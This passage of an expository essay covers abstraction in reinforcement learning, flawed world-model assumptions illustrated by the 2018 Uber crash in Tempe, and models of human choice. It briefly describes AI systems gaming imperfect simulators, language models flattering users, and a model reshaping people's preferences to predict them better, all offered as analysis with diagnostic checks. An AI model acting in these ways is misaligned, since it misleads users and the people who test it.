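| 0.95 | 20 | 800ε | ε = 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | ε = 0.005 |

With the robot's discount factor of 0.99, the agent gets a guarantee only for states whose action values differ by at most 0.005 on a scale that runs up to 100.

Real losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues ran experiments with a discount factor of 0.95. In a grid of ten rows and four columns, where the only reward was along the top, every state in a row had the same action values, so merging them cut 40 states to 10 with no loss. In a task where a taxi has to deliver passengers, the model shrank and the agent lost nothing with ε as high as 0.025, where the bound allows it to lose everything. Above that value, performance collapsed, because a taxi gets no reward when merging hides something it needs to reach its destination. Performance fell gradually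 in the random task, which had many nearly equal policies.

In these experiments the researchers solved each task before merging states, to find out how much merging was possible. But an agent that already knows the best action values has no use for a smaller model. Abel raises this objection to exact merging in the thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and hopes that an agent could discover approximate similarities more easily.

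One method that needs less computation is to merge states with similar rewards and transitions, which an agent can compare without first solving the decision problem. Abel and colleagues also bound the loss from this method, but their bound grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is useless unless the rewards and transition probabilities of merged states agree to within about 0.000006.

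Walsh and colleagues suggest solving several tasks in full, noting which variables made no difference in any of them, and ignoring those variables in new tasks. The robot's engineers might solve the task exactly for twenty streets, find that coat colour never mattered, and leave it out for the twenty-first to save effort. This assumes that the twenty-first street is like the others. If it has a school whose pupils all wear red coats, coat colour shows which pedestrians are children, but the robot will ignore it.

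### A simple agent in a complicated world

These results assume that the agent starts with a complete description of the state and then shrinks it. A robot on a real street never has a complete description, only a history of what it has seen and done, which it must compress enough to store.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, study an agent that has a small set of possible summaries of its history and a fixed rule for updating its summary after each action and observation. The world can be arbitrarily complicated and need not be a Markov decision process. Two histories may leave the agent with the same summary even though some action is worth more after one than after the other. Dong and colleagues call the largest such difference in value, over all summaries and actions, the distortion.

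With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that their agent's average reward per step eventually falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion. In some worlds, every policy that relies on the summary alone loses at least the distortion, so no method could improve this guarantee by more than a factor of four in general. The learning time depends on the number of summaries and actions, and on how long it takes to judge the best policy the agent can represent. Neither the learning time nor the loss depends on how complicated the world is.

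For long plans, this guarantee is much better than the earlier one. Spread evenly over time, Abel and colleagues' bound is 2ε/(1 − γ) per step, or 200ε when γ is 0.99, while this one is four times the distortion. The distortion is a slightly different measure from ε because it has to cover every planning horizon above a certain length, but that explains only part of the gap. Dong and colleagues show that some standard planning methods can lose roughly the distortion multiplied by the time it takes to judge a policy.

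Dong and colleagues give the example of a service station that serves one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents a step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and has an even chance of finishing at each step. Customers stay away if any of the last dozen had to wait long. A full description of the station would include those dozen waiting times, but the agent keeps track only of whether a customer is present. Two simpler agents started with slow service and looked for evidence that a change would raise profits, but never found any. Dong and colleagues' agent assumes that every action is good until it has tried it often. It eventually discovered that fast service brings in more customers, and its profits rose towards the maximum of 50 cents a step.

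The guarantee has some practical weaknesses. Even with no distortion, the guaranteed average loss shrinks only with the fifth root of time, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as long. Calculating the distortion requires knowing the best action values. And because the distortion is the largest difference over all histories, a single unusual history can make it large.

### Actions that last many steps

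An agent can also merge moments. The robot doesn't have to decide every second whether to drive on, stop or steer left. It can decide to cross the road, and let a smaller program handle the details until it reaches the other side. Such a multi-step action consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. If it lasts N steps, its value is the expected total of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γᴺ × (value of the state where it ends)

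with the last reward in the sum being the one at step N − 1.

Choosing actions less often can greatly reduce the number of possible plans. If an agent picks one of three actions every second, a 100-second trip has 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If it picks one every 20 seconds, there are 3⁵, or 243.

Fewer decisions also mean fewer chances to make a mistake. If every multi-step action takes 20 steps, the agent in effect has a discount factor of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, from one decision to the next. Abel and colleagues' argument then gives a bound of about 60ε instead of 20,000ε. This bound is on the loss compared with the best plan that uses the same multi-step actions, which may be worse than the best plan overall. For example, a robot that chooses its route only at street corners will miss a short cut that starts halfway down a street.

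Breaking a task into parts also lets the agent ignore different things at different times. The robot can ignore the customer's address while it crosses the road, and the traffic light while it waits at her door. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives a condition under which this is safe. It divides the variables into those the subtask keeps, X, and those it ignores, Y. However the agent carries out the subtask, Y must not affect how X changes, how long each step of the subtask takes, or the rewards the agent collects along the way. The address meets this condition while the robot is crossing the road, but not when the robot has to choose which road to cross.

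### Keeping only what predicts reward

A model can be much smaller still if it only has to give the right values. Planning programs work out values by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The update gives state s the new number

(Tv)(s) = expected value of [r + γ v(next state)]

when the agent follows π. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if both give the same result for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will never notice which model it has.

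Adding policies or functions to the set rules out more models, until only the true one is left. In a task with 100 states and three actions, specifying all the transition probabilities takes 29,700 independent numbers. When the chosen policies cover all three actions and a model only has to give correct results for ten functions, up to 27,000 dimensions of freedom can still remain by Grimm and colleagues' formula, but none remain with 100 independent functions.

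The designer can use that freedom to make the model small. In tests on simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, Grimm and colleagues' models generally led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, and the advantage was largest when the models had to be small. A model trained to predict everything uses some of its limited capacity on details the planner never needs. The game-playing program MuZero is the best-known system that trains its model to predict just what the planner uses. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, MuZero's training measures errors only in the predicted rewards, values and moves.

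But such a model works only for the purpose its designers had in mind. Suppose the robot carries parcels through a lobby with a vase in it. The short route passes close to the vase, and the robot breaks it half the time it goes that way. The engineers reward the robot only for deliveries, so a model that leaves out the vase gives the right value for every route. If they later add a penalty of 20 for each broken vase, the true value of the short route falls by 10. The robot's model doesn't include the vase, so the robot can't work this out, however long it plans. To learn which movements break vases, it needs either its old recordings or new trials with vases.

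Other methods share this problem with value equivalence. All five tests measure relevance by the agent's current reward function, so even the strictest lets the robot merge a broken vase with an intact one if the broken vase brings the same rewards and never gets in the way. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up by Grimm and others, requires only that the model get the long-run value of each policy right. A model can do that for every possible policy without representing the vase at all.

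MuZero has a milder form of the same problem even when the reward stays the same. Jinke He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that its model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had learned from, which limits how much planning can improve its play. MuZero's search reduces this problem by favouring moves to which its policy already gives high probability, because the model predicts those moves best.

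The engineers can protect themselves by making the model predict more than the current reward requires. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that is correct for two functions is correct for every weighted sum of them. If the robot's model correctly predicts both deliveries and the state of the vase, the engineers can therefore change the penalty from 20 to 50 without retraining it. For plans of many steps, the model must also be correct for the new functions that each update produces. The engineers still have to think of the vase before it matters, or build a model that tracks many things that will never matter.

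### How people simplify a maze

People also drop details when they plan, and they can change what they drop from one task to the next. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study later published in *Nature*, propose that people choose a simplification by weighing its usefulness against its complexity. In their mazes, the details are obstacles:

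value of a simplification = usefulness of the resulting plan − number of obstacles included

Usefulness is how well the plan works in the real maze, which still contains any obstacles the planner ignored. Each move lowers the score by 1, and so does each obstacle the planner includes, so an obstacle is worth including only if that saves more than one move. Suppose that including a wall near the start saves four moves and including a block in the far corner saves none. Including only the wall then scores 3 higher than including neither, while including both scores 2 higher than including neither.

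In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles they should include according to the theory. To check whether this was just because people notice whatever is close to their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which an obstacle far from the best path mattered a great deal to the choice of path. Afterwards, they showed people two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted both how accurate people were and how confident they felt.

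Looking at a maze or moving through it might also have left memories unrelated to planning. To check, the researchers showed the same patterns to new participants who had a different task, and had others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers accounted for what these people remembered, the theory still explained part of what the planners remembered. In a further experiment, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which ones they would uncover. Ho and colleagues also combined their theory with ten rival explanations to predict each of their nine measures. For every measure, leaving out their theory worsened the predictions the most or second most.

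The theory doesn't explain how people find a good simplification. To make its predictions, Ho and colleagues' program made a plan for every subset of the obstacles. With seven obstacles, that meant 128 plans, which is far more work than making one plan for the complete maze. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do this. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes that people build up their simplified picture while they plan, which takes less computation. This account fits the mouse data better. Its predictions correlated with actual uncovering at 0.88 in one set of mazes and 0.95 in the other, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original theory. So people do seem to plan with a partial picture, but the claim that they balance complexity and usefulness optimally now looks less secure.

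### Whether an agent's categories will match ours

If the engineers want to tell the robot to spare the vase, it helps if the robot's model already contains something that corresponds to a vase. It often will, according to the natural abstraction hypothesis developed by John Wentworth. Most details of an object affect only what is right next to it, and a short summary captures everything about the object that affects things further away. The hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same summaries, because the world determines what those summaries are.

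Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of this precise in *Natural Latents*. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed itself. A latent variable Λ is natural for two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: for an agent that knows Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help to predict X₂.
- Redundancy: an agent can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

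Suppose the pavement is icy on half of all mornings, and the robot can't see ice. Each pedestrian walks at 2 or 3 kilometres per hour on icy mornings and at 5 or 6 on dry ones, with equal chances and regardless of what anyone else does. If the first pedestrian walks at 2, the robot can predict that the second will also be slow. But if it already knows about the ice, the first pedestrian's speed doesn't help it predict whether the second will walk at 2 or 3, so "icy or dry" satisfies the condition called mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because either pedestrian's speed alone reveals whether there is ice. Since "icy or dry" meets both conditions, it is a natural latent.

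Another robot might organise its model around the first pedestrian's exact speed, X₁. This also satisfies mediation, since a robot that already knows X₁ learns nothing more from observing it. It fails redundancy, because nobody can work out the first pedestrian's exact speed from the second's. This robot can still understand the first robot, because it can translate speeds of 2 and 3 into "icy" and speeds of 5 and 6 into "dry".

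This kind of translation is always possible when two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, one using a natural latent Λ and the other using any variable M that satisfies mediation. For any value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but each reveals Λ. Two independent observations can't always agree about something that varies, so Λ must be constant for each value of M, and anyone who knows M can work out Λ. If M is also a natural latent, the translation works both ways. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee translation.

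In practice the conditions hold only approximately. If pedestrians are equally likely to walk at 2, 3 or 4 on ice and at 4, 5 or 6 on dry ground, a third of them walk at 4 on either surface, so one pedestrian's speed is a poor guide to whether there is ice. But the chance that ten pedestrians all walk at 4 is one in 59,049, so "icy or dry" is very nearly a natural latent for two groups of ten. Large-scale facts that leave traces in many places come closest to meeting the definition.

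The theorem is relevant to MIRI's diamond problem, in which an agent has to keep recognising diamond after it learns that atoms have parts. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the old theory's natural latents can be worked out from the new theory's variables if the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world and the new variables explain all the interactions between those parts. Someone who defined diamond as a natural latent could then keep the definition. Wentworth and Lorell call these conditions a first step, and add that agents who want to communicate would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

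All this assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions. The robot with no vase in its model doesn't predict what people in the lobby will see, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and value equivalence tends to produce agents like this. Some categories that people care about also have few observable effects. If an unmarked boundary between the pavement and somebody's garden runs across tarmac, the robot can't locate it from any view of the street.

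The theorem also doesn't show that trained systems will use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it should suit a system that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. This argument is a reason to look for natural latents in neural networks, but it doesn't establish that the networks use them.

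In a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, a network predicted planetary orbits very well but gave the wrong forces. This is evidence against a broad version of the hypothesis, since one might expect every good physicist to share the concept of force. It is weaker evidence against the theorem. Any stretch of a planet's path is enough to work out its whole orbit, and the orbit is enough to predict every other stretch. The orbit is therefore a natural latent for two stretches of the path, and a network can represent it without calculating a force.

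Human categories also vary more than the hypothesis might suggest, because people ignore different details in different tasks. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) builds on Ho and colleagues' theory to show what happens when a machine learning a person's goals overlooks this. In its hardest case, the person doesn't understand one feature of the task, and a machine that assumes she does becomes confident of the wrong goal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the same theory to infer what people ignore from what they do, including a tendency to overlook ice. If the robot assumes its customer saw the ice before she took a short cut and fell, it has to conclude that she doesn't mind falling.

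## Checking the assumptions made about the environment

An agent can track all the right details and still rely on false assumptions about the world. Designers commonly assume that their list of possible events is complete, that people don't adjust their movements to the robot, and that predictions about the world don't change it. They also tend to trust their simulators and to assume that a test can't affect anyone outside it. These assumptions save a lot of work, and when one fails, it usually leaves signs that engineers can look for.

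### The list of things that can happen

Engineers who write software to predict traffic often start with a list of the kinds of things on a road and what each usually does. This lets the software predict a lot from very little data. For example, it can predict that a car in a lane will probably follow the lane, even if it first detected the car a tenth of a second ago. But the software may predict badly when something happens that isn't on the list.

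On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a detailed account of what the software did.

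The software classified each object as a vehicle, a cyclist, a pedestrian or "other". It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was trying to travel along the lane. It treated "other" objects as stationary, and gave no goal to them or to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross the road if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian while it measured her speed. But whenever it reclassified an object, it ignored where the object had been, in effect merging states that differed only in the object's past movements.

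| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
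| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the woman. With 1.2 seconds left, this was impossible, and so was stopping in time within the limits Uber had set on braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, which also gave the operator time to take over. After that second, the software sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles (63 kilometres) per hour.

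The NTSB found that the software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This omission was one of several failures. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. If the operator had been paying attention, she would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight of testing, and listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as a further factor.

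Uber had plenty of evidence that the list was incomplete. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included dummies representing pedestrians. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict pedestrians crossing anywhere and kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

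Keeping the past positions is the more general fix, because nobody can list everything that might cross a road. Software that can't classify an object can still extend the object's recent movement in a straight line. Even the model of pedestrians as gliding discs would probably have predicted, well before the last 1.2 seconds, that the woman would be in the car's path.

If an object's classification keeps changing, the software's list of categories may be incomplete. A real object doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle, so if the software repeatedly switches between the two, perhaps neither category fits. Engineers can search their recordings for such objects, and for those classified as "other", without waiting for an accident.

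### People as independent obstacles

A robot has far less to calculate if it predicts each pedestrian separately than if it predicts them jointly. Suppose five people can each move in eight directions at each of three steps. Each person has 8³, or 512, possible paths, so the robot has to consider 2,560 paths in all. To predict them jointly, it would have to consider every combination of those paths, and there are 8¹⁵, or about 35 trillion.

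In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described a failure they called the freezing robot problem. When a crowd is complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

One apparent cause is uncertainty. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide wants to pass between two people who are 3 metres apart, and its uncertainty about each person's position grows by half a metre per second. The gap it can rely on shrinks by a metre per second and is too narrow after 2.4 seconds. In a crowd, every part of the floor soon becomes a place where somebody might be.

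Better predictions alone are not enough to stop a robot from freezing. Suppose a row of people walks towards the robot with gaps of 0.4 metres between them, and the robot can predict exactly where each person would walk if it weren't there. The gaps are too narrow, so it stops, although the people would have moved apart to let it through. Trautman and Patel give the general argument in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. On average, no planner can do better than one given everybody's future path. If even that planner freezes, researchers can't solve the problem by improving predictions that ignore the robot's effect on people.

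The robot could instead assume that everyone will get out of its way, but this would make it aggressive and possibly dangerous. The researchers' solution is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict all the paths together. The model starts with the probability of each path on its own. For every pair of people at every moment, counting the robot as a person, it then multiplies the probability of the combined paths by

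1 − αe^(−d/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With distances in metres, h = 0.5 and α = 0.99, the factor is about 0.34 for two people 0.2 metres apart and 0.98 for two people 2 metres apart. Paths that nearly collide therefore become improbable, and the most probable combination is often one in which everybody moves aside a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, looks again and repeats the calculation.

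In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot had to travel 6 metres through the people who happened to be there. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, at which point an operator stopped the robot. The last column of the table is an estimate, based on their published counts, of how each planner would have done with the first planner's mix of crowd densities.

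| Planner | Predicts where people are going | Models cooperation | Unsafe runs | Adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | Yes | No | 63% of 126 | 63% |
| Basic cooperative | No | Yes | 28% of 89 | about 42% |
| Cooperative with goals | Yes | Yes | 19% of 108 | about 32% |

In the raw figures, the best planner is more than three times as safe as the non-cooperative one. But the non-cooperative planner was tested in denser crowds on average, and adjusting for this reduces the advantage to about a factor of two. The basic cooperative planner still does better than the non-cooperative one, even though it models each individual more crudely. This supports the argument that modelling cooperation matters more than predicting individuals well.

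The non-cooperative planner often tried to move the robot slowly along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. A fourth planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed down for people, was safe by design but stopped making progress above 0.55 people per square metre. The cooperative planners also became unreliable above 0.8.

Cooperation also depends on people noticing the robot. Cafeteria customers hardly saw the first version, so the researchers gave it a sun hat and a body about the size of a human torso. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. A pedestrian looking at her phone may not make room, so a robot that relies on cooperation still needs to be able to stop.

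*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls a model of joint collision avoidance a prerequisite for getting through dense crowds. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) focus instead on predicting where the robot might freeze or get in people's way, and steering it around the whole area. They report over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenarios. This may be enough when there is a way around, but there may be none when a robot has to cross a full cafeteria.

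If a robot gets stuck in crowds that people walk through easily, its engineers should suspect that its model of people ignores cooperation. They can check by comparing the model's prediction errors for people close to the robot with its errors for people further away. If people turn aside for the robot and the model doesn't account for this, the errors will be larger for the people close to it.

### Predictions that change the outcome

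Most machine learning assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old data, whatever the model predicts. Without some such assumption, it is hard to use past data to learn about the future. But a prediction can change what it predicts if people act on it. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction.

Suppose the delivery company's app tells customers how long they will wait. People who expect a long wait order more at once, and larger orders take longer to load. The average wait in minutes is

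10 + half the published forecast.

The company starts by publishing a forecast of 0, then retrains its model each week on the latest waits.

| Week | Published forecast | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |

Each new forecast fits the previous week's data perfectly and is wrong as soon as the company publishes it. The error halves every week, and the forecast approaches 20. It is stable there because a forecast of 20 produces a wait of 20.

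Retraining doesn't always work this well. If the wait is 10 + b times the forecast, each round multiplies the error by b. With b = −0.5, the forecasts go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle at about 6.7. With b = 1.5, they go 10, 25, 47.5 and grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the measured error rises away from the best prediction. In this example, b has to be between −1 and 1.

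A stable forecast can still be a bad one to publish. The accurate forecast of 20 makes customers wait twice as long as the false forecast of 0 did. The company trains its model to minimise error, so the training does not penalise the longer wait. The same problem arises when an AI influences people's preferences, since it can become better at predicting what people want by changing what they want.

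When the world reacts to a model's forecasts, the model does well on last week's data but then errs in the same direction each time the company releases a new version. Ordinary changes, such as a busy season, can look similar. To tell them apart, the company could show a forecast of 8 minutes in some randomly chosen towns and 12 minutes in others. If the average waits differ by 2 minutes, half of any change in the forecast carries over to the actual wait.

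### Simulators and the planners that exploit them

A robot can practise in a simulator without hurting anyone, and much faster than on a street. The simulator will contain errors, and even small ones may not average out. A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan's predicted value can be high because the simulator is wrong about it.

Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 familiar plans, each with a true value of 5, and 1,000 strange plans, each with a true value of 2. The simulator estimates the value of every plan with a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar plans and 2 for the strange ones. The strange plans have larger errors because the engineers have few recordings of anything like those plans. The best-looking familiar plan will seem worth about 5.3, and the best-looking strange one about 8.5, so the robot chooses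 a strange plan and gets 2. If a faster computer lets it consider a million strange plans, the best-looking one will seem worth about 11.7, but the robot will still get 2.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in 2018, when they trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, and then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early attempts, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imitated monsters from shooting. When the imitation had very little randomness, the monsters hardly ever shot, and the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it survived for 193, slightly fewer than a player who acted at random. Adding randomness made the imitation harder to exploit, and the agent then survived for 918 steps in the imitation but 1,092 in the real game.

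Retraining the simulator on what really happened often corrects such errors, but it can't if no setting of the simulator matches the truth. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply a theory from economics to AI agents in this position. It extends Robert Berk's result about Bayesians whose hypotheses are all false to agents whose own actions determine what they observe. Such an agent ends up believing whichever hypothesis h has the smallest value of

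Σ π(a) D(a, h)

where π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, and D(a, h) measures how badly h predicts the results of a. An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so the agent can be completely wrong about it forever.

Suppose the robot can approach people slowly or briskly, but its simulator uses the same number for how often people give way in both cases. The planner chooses the brisk approach if that number is above 50%. Engineers retrain the simulator on the latest recordings.

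1. Suppose people really give way 80% of the time to a slow robot, because they have time to react, and 20% of the time to a brisk one. After a slow week, the simulator uses 80% for both approaches, and the planner exploits the error by choosing the brisk one. After a brisk week, the simulator uses 20%, and the robot goes back to being slow. It alternates forever.
2. Suppose instead that people give way 20% of the time to a slow robot, because it seems to be waiting for them, and 80% of the time to a brisk one. A robot that starts slowly learns that people rarely give way, so it stays slow and never discovers that the brisk approach would work.

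In the second case, the simulator accurately predicts the results of everything the robot does, so the robot's engineers will see no errors. They can only find out that the simulator is wrong about the brisk approach by letting the robot try it somewhere safe.

Xu and colleagues argue that language models flatter users for a similar reason: the models can't distinguish approval from accuracy. They report that tests on six model families fit their predictions. They use a theorem by the economists Esponda and Pouzo to work out where learning ends up. The theorem assumes that the agent learns as a Bayesian and eventually chooses the best action given its beliefs. Language models may not meet these conditions even approximately, so the tests support the explanation more than the theorem does.

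A simulator with known errors can still be useful if somebody checks its results another way. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how the car's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations. This alone would be weak evidence, since real sensors are worse, but the NTSB also cites tests by a British organisation, Thatcham Research, which drove a real Volvo of the same model towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

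The clearest sign that a planner is exploiting errors in its simulator is a gap between predicted and real results that widens as the planner gets more time to search. If the predictions were merely inaccurate, there would be no particular reason for the gap to widen with more searching.

### Tests that are not closed

Testers put an agent somewhere its actions are supposed to have no real consequences to see what it does when it could cause harm. Suppose the engineers test the robot's bumper in a fenced yard full of dummies and remove the usual penalty for collisions. If somebody leaves the gate open and a child wanders in, the robot has no reason to treat her differently from a dummy. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that misconfigured tests of their models had reached real organisations.

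When this assumption fails, everything inside the test may still look normal. The agent is doing what the testers asked and may even score well. The signs are at the boundary, where something the testers didn't expect enters or leaves. It is therefore better for someone who didn't build the boundary to check it before the test starts.

Uber's test in Tempe was on public roads, so nobody could have thought it was closed. Other people's safety depended on several layers of protection, and Uber had removed some of them. About five months before the crash, it began using one operator in each car instead of two. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and found a way to run both systems together. Testers who believe their test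 is closed should keep protections like these in case they are wrong.

Before relying on an agent's model of its environment, engineers can make five checks:

1. **Events:** Search the recordings for objects whose classification keeps changing, and ask operators what they see that the software has no category for.
2. **Independence:** Compare the prediction errors for people near the agent with those for people far from it.
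3. **Reaction:** Show different predictions to randomly chosen groups and see whether the outcomes differ.
4. **Simulation:** Try the planner's favourite plans safely in the real world, along with some it rejected, and see whether more planning time widens the gap between predicted and real results.
5. **Closure:** Test the boundary before every run, and keep the protections the agent would need if the boundary failed.

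## Choosing a model of how people act

The delivery robot only needs to know where most pedestrians will walk next, but it has to work out what its user wants. Engineers can use a human model for either purpose, but a model that predicts people's actions well may be bad at inferring their goals.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that predicts he will smoke tomorrow will probably be right, but if it infers that he values smoking, it will be wrong. An assistant that relied on that inference might order him more cigarettes.

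Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, found a more extreme gap between predicting people's actions and inferring their goals. Their programs inferred which squares simulated people wanted to reach from how they moved around small grids. When the walls changed, one program predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves, but pursuing the goals it had inferred would have earned less than 3% of the possible reward. Another program predicted only 26% of the moves, but pursuing its inferred goals would have earned 98%. Several moves were often equally good, so a program could infer the right goal and still predict the wrong move.

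### Perfect optimality

The simplest model of human behaviour assumes that people always take the action with the highest expected value. Economists use it to infer people's preferences from their choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the assumption but also call it "wildly successful". It is also easy to implement, since engineers need no psychology and can reuse a robot's planning software to model its user.

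A model that assumes people act optimally gives every mistake a probability of zero, so a single mistake can rule out the person's true goal. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, a network that assumed optimality inferred the goals of a simulated person. Acting on those inferred goals earned 87% of the possible reward when the person was optimal, but only 8.5% when the person sometimes made random mistakes.

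### Boltzmann rationality

The usual way to allow for mistakes is Boltzmann rationality. If U(a) is the value of option a to the person, she chooses it with probability

P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b))

where the sum covers every available option b, and β measures how reliably she picks the better ones. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0. At β = 1 she chooses the better one 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at β = 5 she gets it right 99% of the time.

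A person's mistakes can be useful to the robot. A perfectly rational person picks the better option every time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 3. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so a robot that knows β can tell a weak preference from a strong one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about goals than perfectly rational behaviour.

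The model needs only one extra number, β, but the robot can't always work it out, because doubling β and halving every value leaves the probability of each choice the same. So someone who chooses carelessly between things she cares about a lot looks just like someone who chooses carefully between things she hardly cares about.

A more serious fault is that the model treats all mistakes as random. Suppose the user would like to eat fruit but is tired in the evenings and orders doughnuts eight times out of ten. With β = 1, the robot concludes that doughnuts are worth about 1.4 more to her than fruit. Random mistakes would average out over many evenings, but she keeps making the same one, so the robot only becomes more confident in its wrong conclusion.

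### Routes that are nearly the same

The Boltzmann formula comes from theories about choices between distinct options, whereas routes can differ by tiny amounts. Suppose the user can walk left or right around a pond, and the two routes are equally good. The formula gives each a probability of 1/2. If we add a near-copy of the right-hand route, a few centimetres to one side, the formula gives each of the three routes 1/3. The predicted chance that she goes right rises to 2/3, although her choice is really the same. With a hundred near-copies on the right, that chance would be 99%.

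Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, repair this by dividing each route's weight by the number of similar routes:

P(route) ∝ e^(R(route)) / Σ s(route, other)

Here R is the route's reward and s is its similarity to another route, from 0 to 1 in this example. The sum covers all the routes, including the route itself. If the two right-hand routes count as identical to each other and completely different from the left-hand one, the left-hand route has a weight of 1 and the others have 1/2 each. The chance of going left is then 1/2 again. If the right-hand routes are 80% similar, the chance of going left is 47%.

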